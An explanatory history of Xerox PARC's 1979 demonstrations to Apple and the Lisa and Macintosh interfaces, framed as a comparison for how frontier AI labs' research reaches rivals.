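# Xerox PARC's Demonstrations to Apple and How Frontier AI Research Reaches Rivals

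## What was Xerox PARC, and why compare it with an AI laboratory?

In 1979 Xerox, the American copier company, bought a small stake in Apple Computer, a personal computer maker less than three years old. In return for the chance to invest, Xerox let people from Apple see the work of its California laboratory, the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). That December, a group that included Apple's co-founder Steve Jobs watched PARC researchers operate a computer by pointing at things on its screen. Apple later sold two computers that worked in much the same way, the Lisa and the Macintosh, and people have cited the exchange ever since as the classic case of a company that gave away its future.

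Historians are less sure of the popular version. Stanford University's *The Xerox PARC Visit* compares it to the myth of Prometheus, with Apple's engineers stealing fire from a laboratory that did not understand what it had, and calls that version "wrong in almost every way a story can be wrong". The Computer History Museum's *Xerox PARC* is milder, saying that the visit reinforced work already under way at Apple. Satell (2026), in *The Myth of Xerox PARC and Steve Jobs*, argues that Xerox's openness saved the company from disruption.

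### A laboratory a long way from the copiers

Xerox founded PARC in 1970 without a clear idea of what it was for. Late in 1969 the chairman, Peter McColough, had told securities analysts that Xerox would develop "the architecture of information", a phrase that neither he nor his speechwriter could define. Jack Goldman, who ran research at Xerox, gave a plainer explanation in IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985). Xerox had just bought a mainframe computer manufacturer, and Goldman told McColough that a company in the computer business needed a computer laboratory. The lack of a clear purpose suited the researchers. Managers didn't assign projects, so anyone with an idea started work on it and tried to persuade colleagues to join.

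Goldman chose George Pake, a physicist and university provost, to run the laboratory, and Pake hired Robert Taylor to help find the computer scientists. In the 1960s Taylor had directed the office at ARPA, the US military's Advanced Research Projects Agency, that paid for much of the decade's most important computer research, and he recruited heavily from the people he had funded there. Others came from Douglas Engelbart's group at SRI, a research institute in nearby Menlo Park. That group had developed the computer mouse and done early work on windows. So, as Stanford University points out, PARC's best-known research began with ideas from elsewhere and in many cases greatly improved them. IEEE Spectrum estimated that by the mid-1970s close to half of the world's top 100 computer scientists worked at PARC. Nobody could check such a figure, but it gives an idea of the laboratory's standing.

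Xerox's copier business paid for PARC, but the researchers had few obligations to it. Xerox had its headquarters in Connecticut and made product decisions in Rochester, New York, both across the continent from PARC in California. Alan Kay, who led one of PARC's research groups, described the terms as ten years of "blank-check funding", with no promise from Xerox to turn the results into products. When the researchers wanted a PDP-10, a computer made by the Digital Equipment Corporation, Xerox objected because its new subsidiary competed with Digital, and offered them a Xerox machine. They built a working imitation of the PDP-10 instead. Of PARC's famous projects, only the laser printer, which uses a laser to draw a page onto a copier's drum, was close to Xerox's main business. Yet its inventor, Gary Starkweather, had moved to California because a manager doubted that anyone in Rochester would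 listen to him.

The distance made it harder for Xerox to turn PARC's prototypes into products, and until 1976 the company had no organisation with that job. In August 1976 Xerox rejected a proposal to mass-produce PARC's personal computer, and it did not sell the Star, an office workstation built on the same ideas, until 1981.

Outsiders came and went at PARC. At a staff meeting in 1971, Goldman praised a suggestion about how the laboratory might report its results, unaware that the man who made it worked at Stanford and had come with friends. Xerox tightened security after an article in *Rolling Stone* embarrassed it in 1973, and staff began to wear badges. But demonstrations continued, and Stanford University estimates that about 2,000 people saw PARC's computer in 1975 alone. Accounts differ on how much PARC published. According to Stanford, its researchers published widely, but IEEE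 Spectrum counted relatively few articles in the first five years. They could both be right if PARC published more later in the decade. Either way, the computer's existence was no secret by 1979.

### The Alto and its screen

Most people who used a computer in the 1970s did so through a command line. They typed an instruction in an exact form, such as DELETE followed by a document's name, and the computer either carried it out or returned an error message. The screen didn't list the available instructions, so users had to remember them or look them up in a manual.

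The screens of the time suited this way of working. A typical display divided the screen into a grid and put one ready-made letter or digit in each cell. This took very little memory. At one byte per character, 24 lines of 40 characters need 960 bytes. A bitmapped display gives every dot on the screen its own place in memory, and software can switch each dot on or off, so it can show any typeface, any drawing, or both together. But it needs far more memory. A black-and-white screen 600 dots wide and 800 tall has 480,000 dots, which take up 60,000 bytes at one bit each. The Apple II, Apple's main product in 1979, came with at most 48K bytes (about 49,000) of main memory for everything it did.

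PARC could afford to ignore such limits. In September 1972 Butler Lampson and Chuck Thacker, two researchers with a design in mind, asked Kay whether he had any money. He had about $250,000 set aside for other equipment. Thacker and a colleague, Ed McCreight, began building in November. By 1 April 1973 the prototype of the Alto, an experimental personal computer with a bitmapped screen, was displaying "Alto lives". By the end of 1976 about 200 Altos were in daily use at PARC and elsewhere in Xerox. Many were linked to one another and to laser printers by Ethernet, a network PARC had also invented.

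Users controlled the Alto largely with Engelbart's mouse. Larry Tesler, a PARC researcher, had set out to show that the mouse was a bad idea. He brought in people who had never used a computer, let them edit text with arrow keys for an hour, and then gave them a mouse. He told IEEE Spectrum that after a couple of minutes with it, they never went back to the keys. The test was informal and Tesler was recalling it years later, but the result was the opposite of what he had hoped for.

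Tesler also campaigned against modes. In the editing system that PARC had taken over from SRI, the user chose an action and then its target, and the meaning of each key depended on the action in force. I stood for insert and J for scroll, but a user who pressed I, changed their mind and pressed J would insert a letter J into the document instead of scrolling. Tesler wanted users to select a word first and then choose what to do with it, so that they could change the selection freely before committing to an action. Programmers at PARC, who had learned the old system and liked it, resisted. Tesler then watched a newly hired secretary struggle to learn the old system, a test that apparently nobody had done before.

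Together, these pieces make up what is now called a graphical user interface, which lets people control a computer through windows, small pictures called icons, lists of commands called menus, and a pointer. Almost everyone who uses a computer today has one. The windows can overlap like sheets of paper on a desk, and Diana Merry of PARC first made them do so on the Alto in 1973. Kay explained that the Alto's screen was small and overlapping was the only way to fit enough on it.

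Much of this took shape inside Smalltalk, the programming language and working environment that Kay's group built. Ordinary programs of the period used procedures that operated on passive data, whereas a Smalltalk program consists of objects that send one another messages. A window, for example, is an object that contains instructions for moving and redrawing itself, so another part of the program can move it by sending it a message. Kay originally wanted a language simple enough for a child, but the 1976 version was faster and aimed at serious programmers.

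Smalltalk also needed to draw quickly on the screen, and Dan Ingalls made this possible with an operation called BitBlt, which copies a block of dots from one part of memory to another. To open a menu, the computer can save the patch of screen underneath, draw the menu on top, and copy the patch back when the user is done. Ingalls showed the result to the whole of PARC early in 1975. His colleagues were some of the best programmers in the world and had just watched it work, but they still came up afterwards to ask how he did it and whether they could have the code. Within two months, people were using it throughout the laboratory.

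### Apple in 1979

Apple was small and growing fast when it visited PARC. Its accounts appear in a preliminary prospectus for employee share plans, dated 31 December 1980, which the US securities regulator released in response to a public-records request (SEC, 2018). In the year to September 1979, Apple sold about 35,100 Apple IIs and had net sales of $47.9 million, six times the previous year's, and net income of $5.1 million. It spent $3.6 million on research and development, also six times the previous year's amount, and $4.1 million on marketing. A year later, its sales had reached $117 million and it employed 152 people in research, product development and related engineering. PARC, a laboratory with no products to ship, had about 350 staff in 1985.

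At the end of 1980, Jobs was Apple's vice-chairman and Michael Scott was its chief executive. In a July corporate profile, Apple (1980) described personal computing as an industry barely six years old with retail sales approaching $700 million. Apple's main competitors were Radio Shack and Commodore, which also sold computers for less than $5,000.

Xerox was not yet among them. By December 1980, however, the prospectus in the SEC release named Xerox among several large companies that Apple expected to compete with more directly in office computing if its new products succeeded. Xerox had therefore opened its laboratory in 1979 to a firm that was becoming a rival. Apple also put little faith in legal protection. It held four US patents and told investors that its success depended mainly on the skills of its staff.

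### From a computer laboratory to an AI laboratory

People in AI have compared their own work with PARC. In Business Insider's *We talked to the tech chief of Elon Musk's new company*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman named PARC as an "inspiration" for the new company's organisation. High (2016), in *OpenAI Cofounder Greg Brockman Is Building The Xerox PARC Of AI*, reported that Brockman hoped to foster a comparable laboratory and counted Kay among his influences. OpenAI was then a non-profit that meant to give scientists time. Today it is a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time, and it competes with Anthropic, Google and others to sell them. PARC's position was different because its parent, Xerox, could support itself with its copier business whether or not the research led anywhere.

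An AI model of this kind consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to what a user types. At the start of training, the weights are arbitrary and the output is nonsense. The developer then runs enormous amounts of text through the model, has it predict each next fragment, measures how far off the prediction was, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions, and further rounds of training on particular tasks, the weights hold everything the model has learned. They are stored as files, so anyone who obtains a copy and has enough suitable computers can run the model.

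A model's weights contain very little information about how the developer produced them. Training know-how covers which data to collect and discard, how to arrange the calculations, how to keep a run of several months from failing, and which promising ideas did not work. Some of it is in code and internal documents, and some is only in the heads of staff. Computing power requires specialised chips, buildings and electricity, which a rival has to buy or rent because it cannot copy them. Someone who stole the weights would have today's model but little help in building the next one. An engineer who changes employers may bring no weights but years of know-how, which the new employer can do little with unless it has the chips.

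In economics, a spillover is a benefit that one firm's research gives to others who did not pay for it. PARC produced spillovers long before Apple's visit. Thacker built a device to weed out faulty memory chips, many of them from Intel, and Intel eventually used a later version on its own production line. The Osborne 1, a portable computer that went on sale in 1981, is a less certain case. Adam Osborne had reportedly toured PARC about nine months earlier, when pictures of a portable prototype hung in plain view, but the timing is only weak evidence that he used what he saw. Apple's case differs from both because Xerox received the chance to buy Apple's shares before the public could, though whether that was a fair price is a separate question from whether the ideas reached Apple.

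This report tests whether Xerox PARC is a good comparison for an AI laboratory that is ahead of its rivals and lets one of them see unreleased work in return for something it wants. Xerox received shares, while an AI developer might receive investment, computing power or a large customer. How much the visitor gains depends first on how much of the invention is visible. A graphical user interface is unusually visible because anyone who has watched a menu open and close knows what to build, though they may still want the code, as Ingalls's colleagues did. A demonstration of an AI model proves that a capability exists but reveals almost nothing about the weights or the training behind it. With longer access, a rival that can put questions to the model in bulk can train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation.

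## What did Xerox and Apple agree, and what was Apple shown?

Xerox agreed to buy Apple shares on 9 August 1979, about four months before Jobs and his colleagues watched a demonstration of the Alto. It bought the shares outright for about $1.05 million, and would have lost the money if Apple had failed. People often say, mistakenly, that Xerox received stock options, which would have let it wait to see how Apple did before deciding whether to buy at a price fixed in advance.

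Most histories report that Xerox bought 100,000 Apple shares at $10.50 each, but Apple's prospectus for its first public share offering, in December 1980, lists 800,000 shares at $1.3125. Both are right, because Apple split its stock four-for-one and two-for-one in 1980, so each share bought in 1979 became eight, each at an eighth of the price.

| | Shares | Price per share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
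| Purchase, August 1979 | 100,000 | $10.50 | $1.05 million |
| The same purchase after the 1980 splits | 800,000 | $1.3125 | $1.05 million |
| Whole stake at the offer price, 12 December 1980 | 800,000 | $22.00 | $17.6 million |
| Shares Xerox sold in the offering | 80,000 | $20.70 | $1.66 million |
| Shares Xerox kept, at the price on 26 December 1980 | 720,000 | $35.56 | $25.6 million |

Just before the offering, Xerox owned 1.6% of Apple. It sold a tenth of its shares in the offering for about $600,000 more than its whole stake had cost. The public paid $22 a share, and the sellers received $20.70 after the underwriting banks took their cut. The price from two weeks later is in the employee-share filing that the SEC (2018) released.

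Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *Raw footage*, wrote that Xerox bought its shares "at bargain prices". Xerox paid about 11 times the earnings per share in Apple's accounts for the year to September 1979, adjusted for the splits. That was cheap for a company whose sales had just grown sixfold, though Apple was less than three years old and Xerox could not easily have resold the shares. Investors in the public offering paid about 90 times the following year's earnings. Between the two purchases, the share price rose almost seventeenfold while earnings per share only doubled. Most of Xerox's gain therefore came from investors paying far more for each dollar of Apple's profit, which Xerox could hardly have counted on in August 1979.

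It is unclear when Xerox sold its remaining 720,000 shares. Tesler, the PARC researcher who had tested the mouse, thought it sold them at the offering or six months later. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Larry Tesler, part 2 of 3* (2016), he guessed that so small a stake had escaped the usual freeze on sales, but it had not. Shareholders who sold in the offering had promised to keep the rest of their shares until 12 March 1981 unless the underwriters agreed otherwise. Even after that date, anyone who had bought shares privately generally had to hold them for two years before selling them on the open market. For Xerox, that meant waiting until August 1981 unless Apple registered the shares for sale sooner.

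*What Really Happened* (Heath R., 2020), an essay by a guide at the Living Computers museum, says that Xerox sold all its Apple shares before the offering for about $1.2 million, and that the stake was 5–8% of Apple. Neither the timing nor the size of the stake can be right. Xerox was still on Apple's list of shareholders in December 1980, and 5% of the company would have been about 2.5 million shares, more than Xerox held. The essay has some of the fullest detail on the visits to PARC, but these mistakes are a reason to check it against other accounts where possible.

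### What each company wanted

Jobs made the first move, according to Hiltzik in *Inside the 1979 Silicon Valley demo that made Apple what it is*. Hiltzik, a Los Angeles Times columnist, interviewed many of those involved for a 1999 book about PARC. He writes that Jobs knew Xerox wanted to invest in Apple before it went public, and in April 1979 offered it Apple shares in return for access to PARC's technology. Jobs did not yet know which technology he wanted.

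Tesler recalled that Xerox approached Apple. In a talk transcribed in Mac History's *PARC scientist Larry Tesler recalls Jobs' famous Xerox visits*, he described business-development people arriving from the East Coast in search of a partner. Elmer-DeWitt dates the talk to November 2011, 32 years after the event, and Tesler said elsewhere that he took no part in the negotiations. Still, the two accounts are compatible, since Xerox could have sought a deal with Apple and Jobs could have decided what to ask for in return.

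Tesler traced Xerox's interest in Apple to the copier business. Xerox's patents had expired, Asian companies had entered the market, and the competition had exposed Xerox's high manufacturing costs. If Xerox struggled to make copiers at a competitive price, it would probably have the same trouble with PARC's computers. Apple, meanwhile, was making Apple IIs cheaply and in large numbers. Tesler summarized Xerox's thinking as "they'll make our machines for us", adding "or something like that". He was describing other people's discussions, held far from his own office, so the details may have been different.

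Tesler knew more about the visits to PARC from headquarters. Roy Lahr, who worked on new ventures for Xerox, was one of a few executives who believed that the company would never matter in personal computing unless it changed. He came to ask whether the hobby computers then on sale were a threat. Most researchers told the visitors that these machines were "Mickey Mouse stuff" compared with what PARC was going to produce, and might even help by showing customers how little a cheap computer could do. Lahr found about four people who disagreed, six at most. One was Tesler, who owned a Commodore computer and went to meetings of the Homebrew Computer Club, a local enthusiasts' group. He recalled that many of his colleagues regarded the dissenters as pariahs.

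The majority were counting on the Star. Xerox designed it for offices where many people would share a network, and Hiltzik writes that a complete installation with several terminals could cost as much as $250,000. A basic Apple II cost $1,850 in 1980. The researchers were right that the Apple II could do far less than their own machines, but Lahr was worried about who would be selling computers by the million, and the Star was hardly competing for that market.

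Xerox also had a simpler reason to buy: it expected to make money. Heath R. describes venture capitalists competing fiercely for a share of Apple, and says that Xerox's venture arm, the Xerox Development Corporation, lacked the leading firms' connections. Xerox, however, was the only one that could offer access to PARC. Apple does not seem to have been desperate for the cash. A million dollars would have covered more than a quarter of its research and development spending that year, but other investors would gladly have supplied it.

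Tesler said that, as part of the arrangement, Xerox also sold Apple's computers in Latin America for a few years. Apple had little presence outside the United States, while Xerox's Latin American sales force already visited companies throughout the region to sell and repair copiers. "Apple Latin America was really Xerox Latin America", he said. He had never seen this in print, and David Brock, one of the historians interviewing him, had never heard of it. The claim therefore rests on Tesler's word, though it would help explain why Xerox accepted a deal that otherwise gave it little beyond its shares.

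The person at Apple who most wanted Jobs to see PARC was Jef Raskin, an engineer who had spent time at the laboratory and had friends there. He had to overcome Jobs's conviction that a corporation as large as Xerox could not do anything interesting. Hiltzik writes that Raskin goaded Jobs into asking for access in exchange for the shares. In Stanford's *Jef Raskin on PARC and the Macintosh*, Raskin agreed that he had meant the visit to show Jobs how important the technology was, but said he knew nothing about the share deal at the time. The simplest reading is that Raskin campaigned for a visit and other people made the deal that allowed a fuller one.

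Tesler said that Xerox's business-development people signed the deal without asking the PARC researchers whose work it covered.

### What Xerox had promised

The price of the shares is on record, but what Xerox promised in return is much less clear. Hiltzik and Heath R. describe an invitation to PARC, while Tesler described a promise to disclose everything "cool" going on there. Xerox could have honoured an invitation by giving Apple the tour that thousands of people had already taken, but to disclose everything, it would have had to show Apple research that PARC kept from almost all outsiders. By December the two companies were arguing over which of these Xerox owed Apple.

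Tesler recalled some sort of agreed wording. He said he and his colleagues hoped to "meet the letter of the agreement, but not the spirit". Neither he nor the histories quote the wording.

Tesler, Hiltzik and Heath R. do not mention any promise by Apple to keep PARC's work confidential or to stay out of the same market. But there is also little sign that the 1979 deal gave Apple a licence. When Xerox sued Apple in 1989, it claimed that the Macintosh display came from Xerox's work and that Apple had used that work without permission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xerox Sues Apple Over Graphics Software*. The suit concerned the display of the Star, on which Xerox had held a copyright since 1981, so it is indirect evidence about the 1979 deal. According to Tesler, Xerox later licensed Smalltalk to four companies, including Apple, to help it spread. Xerox would not have needed to license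 Smalltalk to Apple if Apple had acquired the software in 1979.

Xerox probably sold Apple the right to look without either company settling what Apple could build afterwards. A contract with a clause that contradicts this may still turn up. If Xerox left the question open, it was careless, because by then it was preparing to sell its own office computer.

Xerox kept helping Apple after the visits. Tat Lam's small company made PARC's mice, more or less one at a time. When Apple needed some while it worked on its own design, Lahr gave Lam permission to sell to Apple too. Lahr also arranged for Apple to get fonts, which arrived on a magnetic tape. Tesler learned of both only after he moved to Apple, where he saw them and asked whether they were legal. His new colleagues told him that they came from Xerox. Heath R. writes that the Apple team left PARC without any code or hardware. That may well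 be true of the day itself, but Apple received some of both later.

### The first showing

Any account of the visits has to rely on conflicting memories. Hiltzik found more conflicting testimony about them than about any other episode in PARC's history, and some former researchers could no longer say whether they had been present or only heard about them. Tesler believed for years that there had been a single demonstration, until other people's descriptions persuaded him that he had combined two in his memory. Alan Kay described one demonstration as if he had watched it, but Tesler thought Kay was on leave at the time.

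Most accounts now agree that PARC gave Apple two demonstrations in December 1979. Heath R. puts the first early in the month and the second two days later. PARC had two versions, an ordinary one for general visitors and a confidential one for senior executives and potential corporate customers. Apple saw the ordinary one first, which included the Alto with its mouse and bitmapped screen, a word processor called Bravo, and a few small programs written in Smalltalk. "What they saw everyone had seen," said Adele Goldberg, one of Smalltalk's main developers. This slightly exaggerates, but PARC had been showing the Alto to visitors for years.

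According to Heath R., Jobs left satisfied. Raskin knew PARC well enough to see what was missing, and in Hiltzik's account he told Jobs that the researchers had held back most of their best work. Jobs then called his contacts at Xerox headquarters to complain.

Stanford University also lists two visits that year but places Jobs only at the second. If that is correct, he wasn't at the first visit to be satisfied by it, and any complaint he made about it was based on what others told him. The accounts may refer to different visits, since several groups from Apple went to PARC and Raskin had arranged for some colleagues to go. Recollections alone can't settle the question. It makes little difference to what Apple learned, because everyone agrees that Jobs and his engineers saw the fuller demonstration.

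Tesler also remembered a separate meeting, which the other participants had trouble placing. Roughly equal numbers of people from each company met in a conference room at PARC to discuss how they might work together. Jobs, who was not Apple's chief executive, at first tried to let others do the talking. Eventually he lost patience, told everyone to stop, and said Apple had to tell Xerox about the Lisa, the office computer it was developing. His colleagues froze, then gave in and described it a little.

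In the 2011 talk, Tesler put this meeting before the first demonstration. In 2016 he thought it might have come between the two. The order matters because, if Apple had already described the Lisa, the researchers knew during the second demonstration that their audience was building a competing product. Apple also disclosed something of its own at this meeting, which accounts of the exchange usually omit.

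### Goldberg's objection

Goldberg generally favoured demonstrations because she thought a potential customer's enthusiasm might persuade Xerox headquarters that PARC's research was worth selling. But Apple was not a potential customer. The Lisa, she told Hiltzik, "had exactly the same mission as the Star". She still hoped to bring Smalltalk to market, and Xerox was proposing to show it to engineers who could understand it and put it into a product. According to Heath R., PARC had never given the confidential demonstration to another company's engineering team.

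She refused to give it, and Xerox's management overruled her, as a caption in the Computer History Museum's *Adele Goldberg at Xerox PARC* confirms. Accounts differ on how the order came. Hiltzik writes that Jobs called headquarters after the first visit, and headquarters told PARC to let Apple back in. In Heath R.'s version, Jobs and his team returned to PARC and demanded to see everything, with Jobs shouting "Let's stop this bullshit". Harold Hall, who ran one of PARC's laboratories, tried to calm him down, then went back to his office and found Bill Souders, the head of Xerox's business planning group, on the telephone with instructions to show the visitors whatever they wanted. Tesler placed the confrontation later, during the second demonstration. Jobs complained, "You're still not showing us everything!", the meeting paused while people made calls, and the researchers agreed to show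 more.

There may have been more than one call, but in all three versions Jobs gets his way by going over the researchers' heads, and a Xerox executive with a business relationship to protect makes the decision. Goldberg objected because of what Apple's engineers would be able to do with the information. To weigh that objection properly, the executive would have needed to know the research well, and PARC's history since 1970 gives little reason to think anyone at headquarters did.

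Other PARC researchers were also reluctant to show Apple everything. Hiltzik presents Tesler as the opposite of Goldberg, a man who had almost given up on Xerox and saw no reason to hide anything from Apple, but Tesler's own account was more guarded. In 2011 he said that none of the researchers wanted to show everything, though he was among those who favoured showing more. In 2016 an interviewer asked who besides him had been in favour of showing Apple everything, and mentioned that Goldberg and her camp had been strongly against it. "Well, we all were," Tesler replied, meaning against it, and he added that he had not wanted Apple to see everything. His admission of reluctance is easier to believe because he had spent 17 years at Apple by then and had every reason to look back kindly on the visit.

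### The second showing

Tesler listed those attending from Apple as Jobs, Raskin, chief executive Michael Scott, John Couch, who went on to run the Lisa project, and the programmers Bill Atkinson and Bruce Daniels. Two or three PARC researchers were present at a time and took turns at the computer. Several people remembered it as an Alto, and others as a Dorado, a faster PARC machine that looked much the same in use. Atkinson recalled that the demonstration lasted an hour and a half.

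Tesler went first and Dan Ingalls followed with Smalltalk. Apple's engineers wanted to know what it was like to write, edit and test a program in it, so the researchers had to show them the browser, a window for finding and changing any piece of code in the system. Tesler thought he had probably also demonstrated Gypsy, a text editor he had helped to write. Gypsy was hardly a secret, since thousands of visitors had already walked past it at Ginn, a publisher that was using it. Heath R. says the Ethernet network was shown too, which fits Jobs's later recollection that PARC had shown him a graphical interface, object-oriented programming and networked computers. Jobs said the first had blinded him to the other two.

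The most famous moment came when Jobs saw text scroll up the screen a line at a time and remarked that it would be nicer if it moved smoothly, "pixel by pixel, like paper". Ingalls opened a window of Smalltalk code and made a small edit, after which the text scrolled continuously.

In most systems of the time, a programmer making this change would have had to stop the program, edit its text, run a compiler to translate it into instructions for the machine, and start again. With a large program, Hiltzik says, the process might take hours. Smalltalk allowed programmers to change a program while it was running. The instructions for moving text were in one small piece of code, so Ingalls only had to replace that piece, and the system used the new version the next time anything scrolled. Apple's engineers therefore saw what smooth scrolling looked like and learned that someone with the right tools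 could produce it in seconds.

Tesler told the story a little differently. In his version, Jobs said that everything looked jerky, and Ingalls replied that this was only because the computer was slow and that the fix was one line of code. When Jobs questioned this, Ingalls showed him by editing the program while it ran. Tesler wasn't sure whether the line controlled scrolling or the tracks that windows left on the screen when dragged, but he thought it was more likely the windows. He also remembered that Ingalls found the line quickly because he had made the change before, so the demonstration was less spontaneous than the legend suggests. PARC had deliberately chosen the jerky setting so that Smalltalk would behave the same way on slower machines.

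While Jobs paced around the room, his engineers studied the screen. Accounts of the visit conflict, but Hiltzik, in *The truth about Steve Jobs and Xerox PARC*, says they all describe the engineers' close attention. Atkinson, who had read about Smalltalk as an undergraduate and arrived with questions ready, leaned in so far that Tesler could feel his breath on his neck. Tesler had looked into working at Apple a couple of years earlier and had taken its staff for hobbyists. Now he was answering very good questions from computer scientists, the audience Goldberg had feared.

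At least one of the Apple visitors may have known PARC from working at Xerox. Goldberg remembered being angry that Bruce Horn, who had worked with her group, was there with the Apple party and asking all the right questions. Tesler said this was impossible because Horn joined Apple after Tesler did. He suggested she was thinking of Tom Malloy or Rick Tiberi, both of whom had worked at Xerox, and he believed Malloy had once told him about attending one of the demonstrations. Goldberg may have correctly remembered a former Xerox employee among the visitors but named the wrong person.

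Jobs could not understand why Xerox wasn't selling any of this. "You're sitting on a gold mine!" he told the researchers. His colleagues tried to quiet him, apparently because the two companies were still negotiating and his excitement was not helping Apple's position. Raskin, who had brought Jobs to PARC, wanted Apple to build a machine for a few hundred dollars, operated entirely from the keyboard. The mouse and graphical screen that Jobs loved would have made that impossible. In the hallway afterwards, Raskin told Tesler that he would have to persuade his colleagues at Apple that some of what they had just seen was beside the point.

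### What PARC still held back

The researchers planned to limit the damage by talking about Smalltalk as much as possible. Smalltalk was slow even on PARC's own machines, and Apple's were slower, so they assumed Apple would never want to build it. After Tesler joined Apple, he found that Smalltalk was indeed far too slow to use there. But the researchers could not demonstrate Smalltalk without also showing its windows, menus and text handling, which Apple could build in any language.

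Tesler said that Apple had seen only about 1% of what PARC was doing. Nobody had measured this, but a demonstration of an hour and a half can't have covered much of so large a laboratory's work. Apple's engineers also had to work out for themselves how the software worked, and they got parts of it wrong. Xerox seems not to have shown Apple the Star either. Tesler recalled that when he arrived at Apple in 1980, the former Xerox employees there were still refusing to describe it to their new colleagues, who had to wait until Xerox put it on sale to compare it with the Lisa.

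## How much of the Lisa and the Macintosh came from PARC?

Apple's engineers could learn about PARC's ideas by reading what it published or by seeing the Alto as ordinary visitors. They could also learn from the two demonstrations of December 1979, from working alongside people Apple had hired from PARC and, from 1981, from trying a Star. IEEE Spectrum credited PARC with originating or nurturing the technologies behind the Macintosh, including its mouse and overlapping windows. *Memories of Lisa* (Hsu, 2025) reports that Bill Atkinson, who wrote the Lisa's graphics software, called it a misconception that Apple had merely copied PARC. Both views are partly right. PARC had the general scheme of pointer, windows and menus years before Apple did, but Apple wrote its own software, redesigned the mouse and changed a good deal of the scheme.

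### What Apple had before December 1979

The best evidence on the Lisa comes from three of its software engineers, because they published dated pictures of its screen. Perkins, Keller and Ludolph (1997), in *Inventing the Lisa User Interface*, trace the machine to a proposal of October 1978, and the project began the following spring. The engineers were hardly neutral. Ludolph, Perkins and Keller (1996), in *Inventing the Lisa Interface*, explain that they wrote the history for a book due in 1990 but held it back because Apple was suing Microsoft. Still, their pictures, including one from July 1979, are better evidence than memories.

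That screen belonged to a program for designing business forms, which ran on an Apple II because the Lisa's hardware did not exist yet. Users placed and moved text, lines and boxes with the cursor keys. The bottom of the screen showed what each "soft" function key currently did, so users didn't have to remember commands. The program had no windows and did not use a mouse. Perkins and colleagues thought the goals were right but the result was dull, and most of the team was dissatisfied with it.

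The Macintosh began separately, as Jef Raskin's project. In an essay reposted in *Apple Lisa/Mac and Xerox Alto/Star history* (Casner, 2010), Raskin dated his first work on it to early 1979 and its official approval to September. Stanford University describes papers from that autumn that call for a friendly interface, several fonts, graphics and a graphical input device. That device may not have meant a mouse, since Apple's teams were also trying joysticks and touchpads, and Raskin was still arguing for a keyboard-operated machine after the PARC visit.

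So the visits did not start either project, but the dates do not rule out earlier influence from PARC, whose work had been reaching Apple for years. Raskin, who had known the laboratory since the early 1970s, recalled telling Jobs and his co-founder Steve Wozniak about it in 1976, when they were building their first computer in a garage, but said they were not interested. He said he stopped visiting PARC when he joined Apple in January 1978, to avoid a conflict of interest. Other Apple engineers had learned about the mouse while working for Engelbart. Visitors had been seeing the Alto for years, and a 1975 *BusinessWeek* article described some of PARC's ideas, including cut and paste.

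PARC's publications helped bring about the visits. According to Perkins and colleagues, the visits came after several people at Apple had read Xerox's papers on Smalltalk, one of which Dan Ingalls had presented at a conference in January 1978. Invention & Technology's *The Making Of The Mouse* reports that a version of PARC's mouse also went on sale in the late 1970s for $400, plus $300 for the electronics to connect it to a computer, but few people bought one.

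Some of what looks like PARC's influence on the Macintosh may be older than PARC. In a 1967 thesis, three years before PARC opened, Raskin argued that computers should draw letters as graphics, in any size or typeface, instead of taking them from a fixed set. He made this argument partly to claim credit, and he had no interactive screen to test it on in 1967. Still, because of the thesis, the call for several fonts in the Macintosh papers is weak evidence of borrowing.

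Raskin also said that the Lisa got its bitmapped screen from his project. He told Stanford that in 1979 the Lisa was a "green-screen machine" that could show only ready-made characters. Perkins and colleagues write that the Lisa was meant to have a bitmapped screen like the Apple II's from the start, though one too coarse for detailed graphics. According to Stanford University, the Lisa was moving towards a better screen in 1979 under pressure from both Raskin and Atkinson, despite protests from the hardware engineers. In all of these accounts, the change was under way before Jobs saw the Alto.

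### What the visits changed

People who worked at Apple acknowledge that the Lisa owed a debt to PARC. By February 1980, two months after the visits, a Lisa prototype displayed a window. Perkins and colleagues describe the new windows as "similar to those we saw in Smalltalk". The Lisa kept its soft keys for a time, attached to the bottom of the window, and added the mouse as an alternative to the cursor keys. Tesler, who left PARC for Apple that summer, told the Computer History Museum that the Lisa had no mouse before the demonstrations.

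The visits to PARC look more important than they were because they coincided with the arrival of a new microprocessor. In late 1979, Motorola announced the 68000, which was fast enough to drive a detailed screen, and Apple dropped its plan to design its own processor for the Lisa. The team expected the machine to be idle much of the time while it waited for the user, so the spare processing time could go into a more elaborate interface. Without the 68000, Apple might have been unable to run windows like Smalltalk's. But the chip does not explain why the engineers used the extra speed for windows and a mouse in particular.

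Even after the visits, some of the Lisa's engineers resisted a radical change because Apple planned to announce the machine in 1980, and they were still arguing over whether to rely on the mouse when the first windows appeared. Atkinson told Hiltzik that visiting PARC made him confident that the problems he had run into in designing the Lisa's display had solutions, though not necessarily PARC's. He also wished he had never gone. "Those one and a half hours tainted everything we did," he said, meaning that people credited PARC with what he regarded as original research.

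Atkinson had received an existence proof, meaning he knew that something could be done but not how to do it. His work on overlapping windows shows this especially clearly, because he was wrong about what he had seen.

Suppose one window, 300 dots wide and 200 tall, lies partly under another, which hides a 100-by-100 square at its lower right corner. The part still visible is L-shaped. To update the lower window, a program must fill in the L without painting over the window on top. PARC's basic drawing operation, BitBlt, copied rectangles. Atkinson invented what he called regions, which can describe an area of the screen of any shape. The software takes the outline of the lower window, subtracts whatever lies in front, and draws only inside the region that remains. When the user closes the upper window, the computer has to repaint only the 10,000 dots that were hidden, not the other 50,000.

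Atkinson thought Smalltalk already did this. Bruce Horn, who had worked on Smalltalk at PARC before he joined the Macintosh team, wrote in another essay reposted by Casner that it did not. A Smalltalk user had to click in a window to make it repaint, and a program could not draw in a partly covered window. Pike's *Graphics in overlapping bitmap layers*, written outside both companies, supports Horn. It presents a way to draw in partly or wholly hidden windows as an advance on all earlier window software, and it cites Ingalls's account of Smalltalk's graphics.

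PARC's system supported overlapping windows, as a screen from the 1976 version of Smalltalk, reproduced by the design-history site mprove, shows. Atkinson's mistake was to assume that a program could keep drawing in windows that lay underneath others. People often get this slightly wrong. Thurrott's *Tech Nostalgia*, for example, says he mistakenly believed that the system supported overlapping windows.

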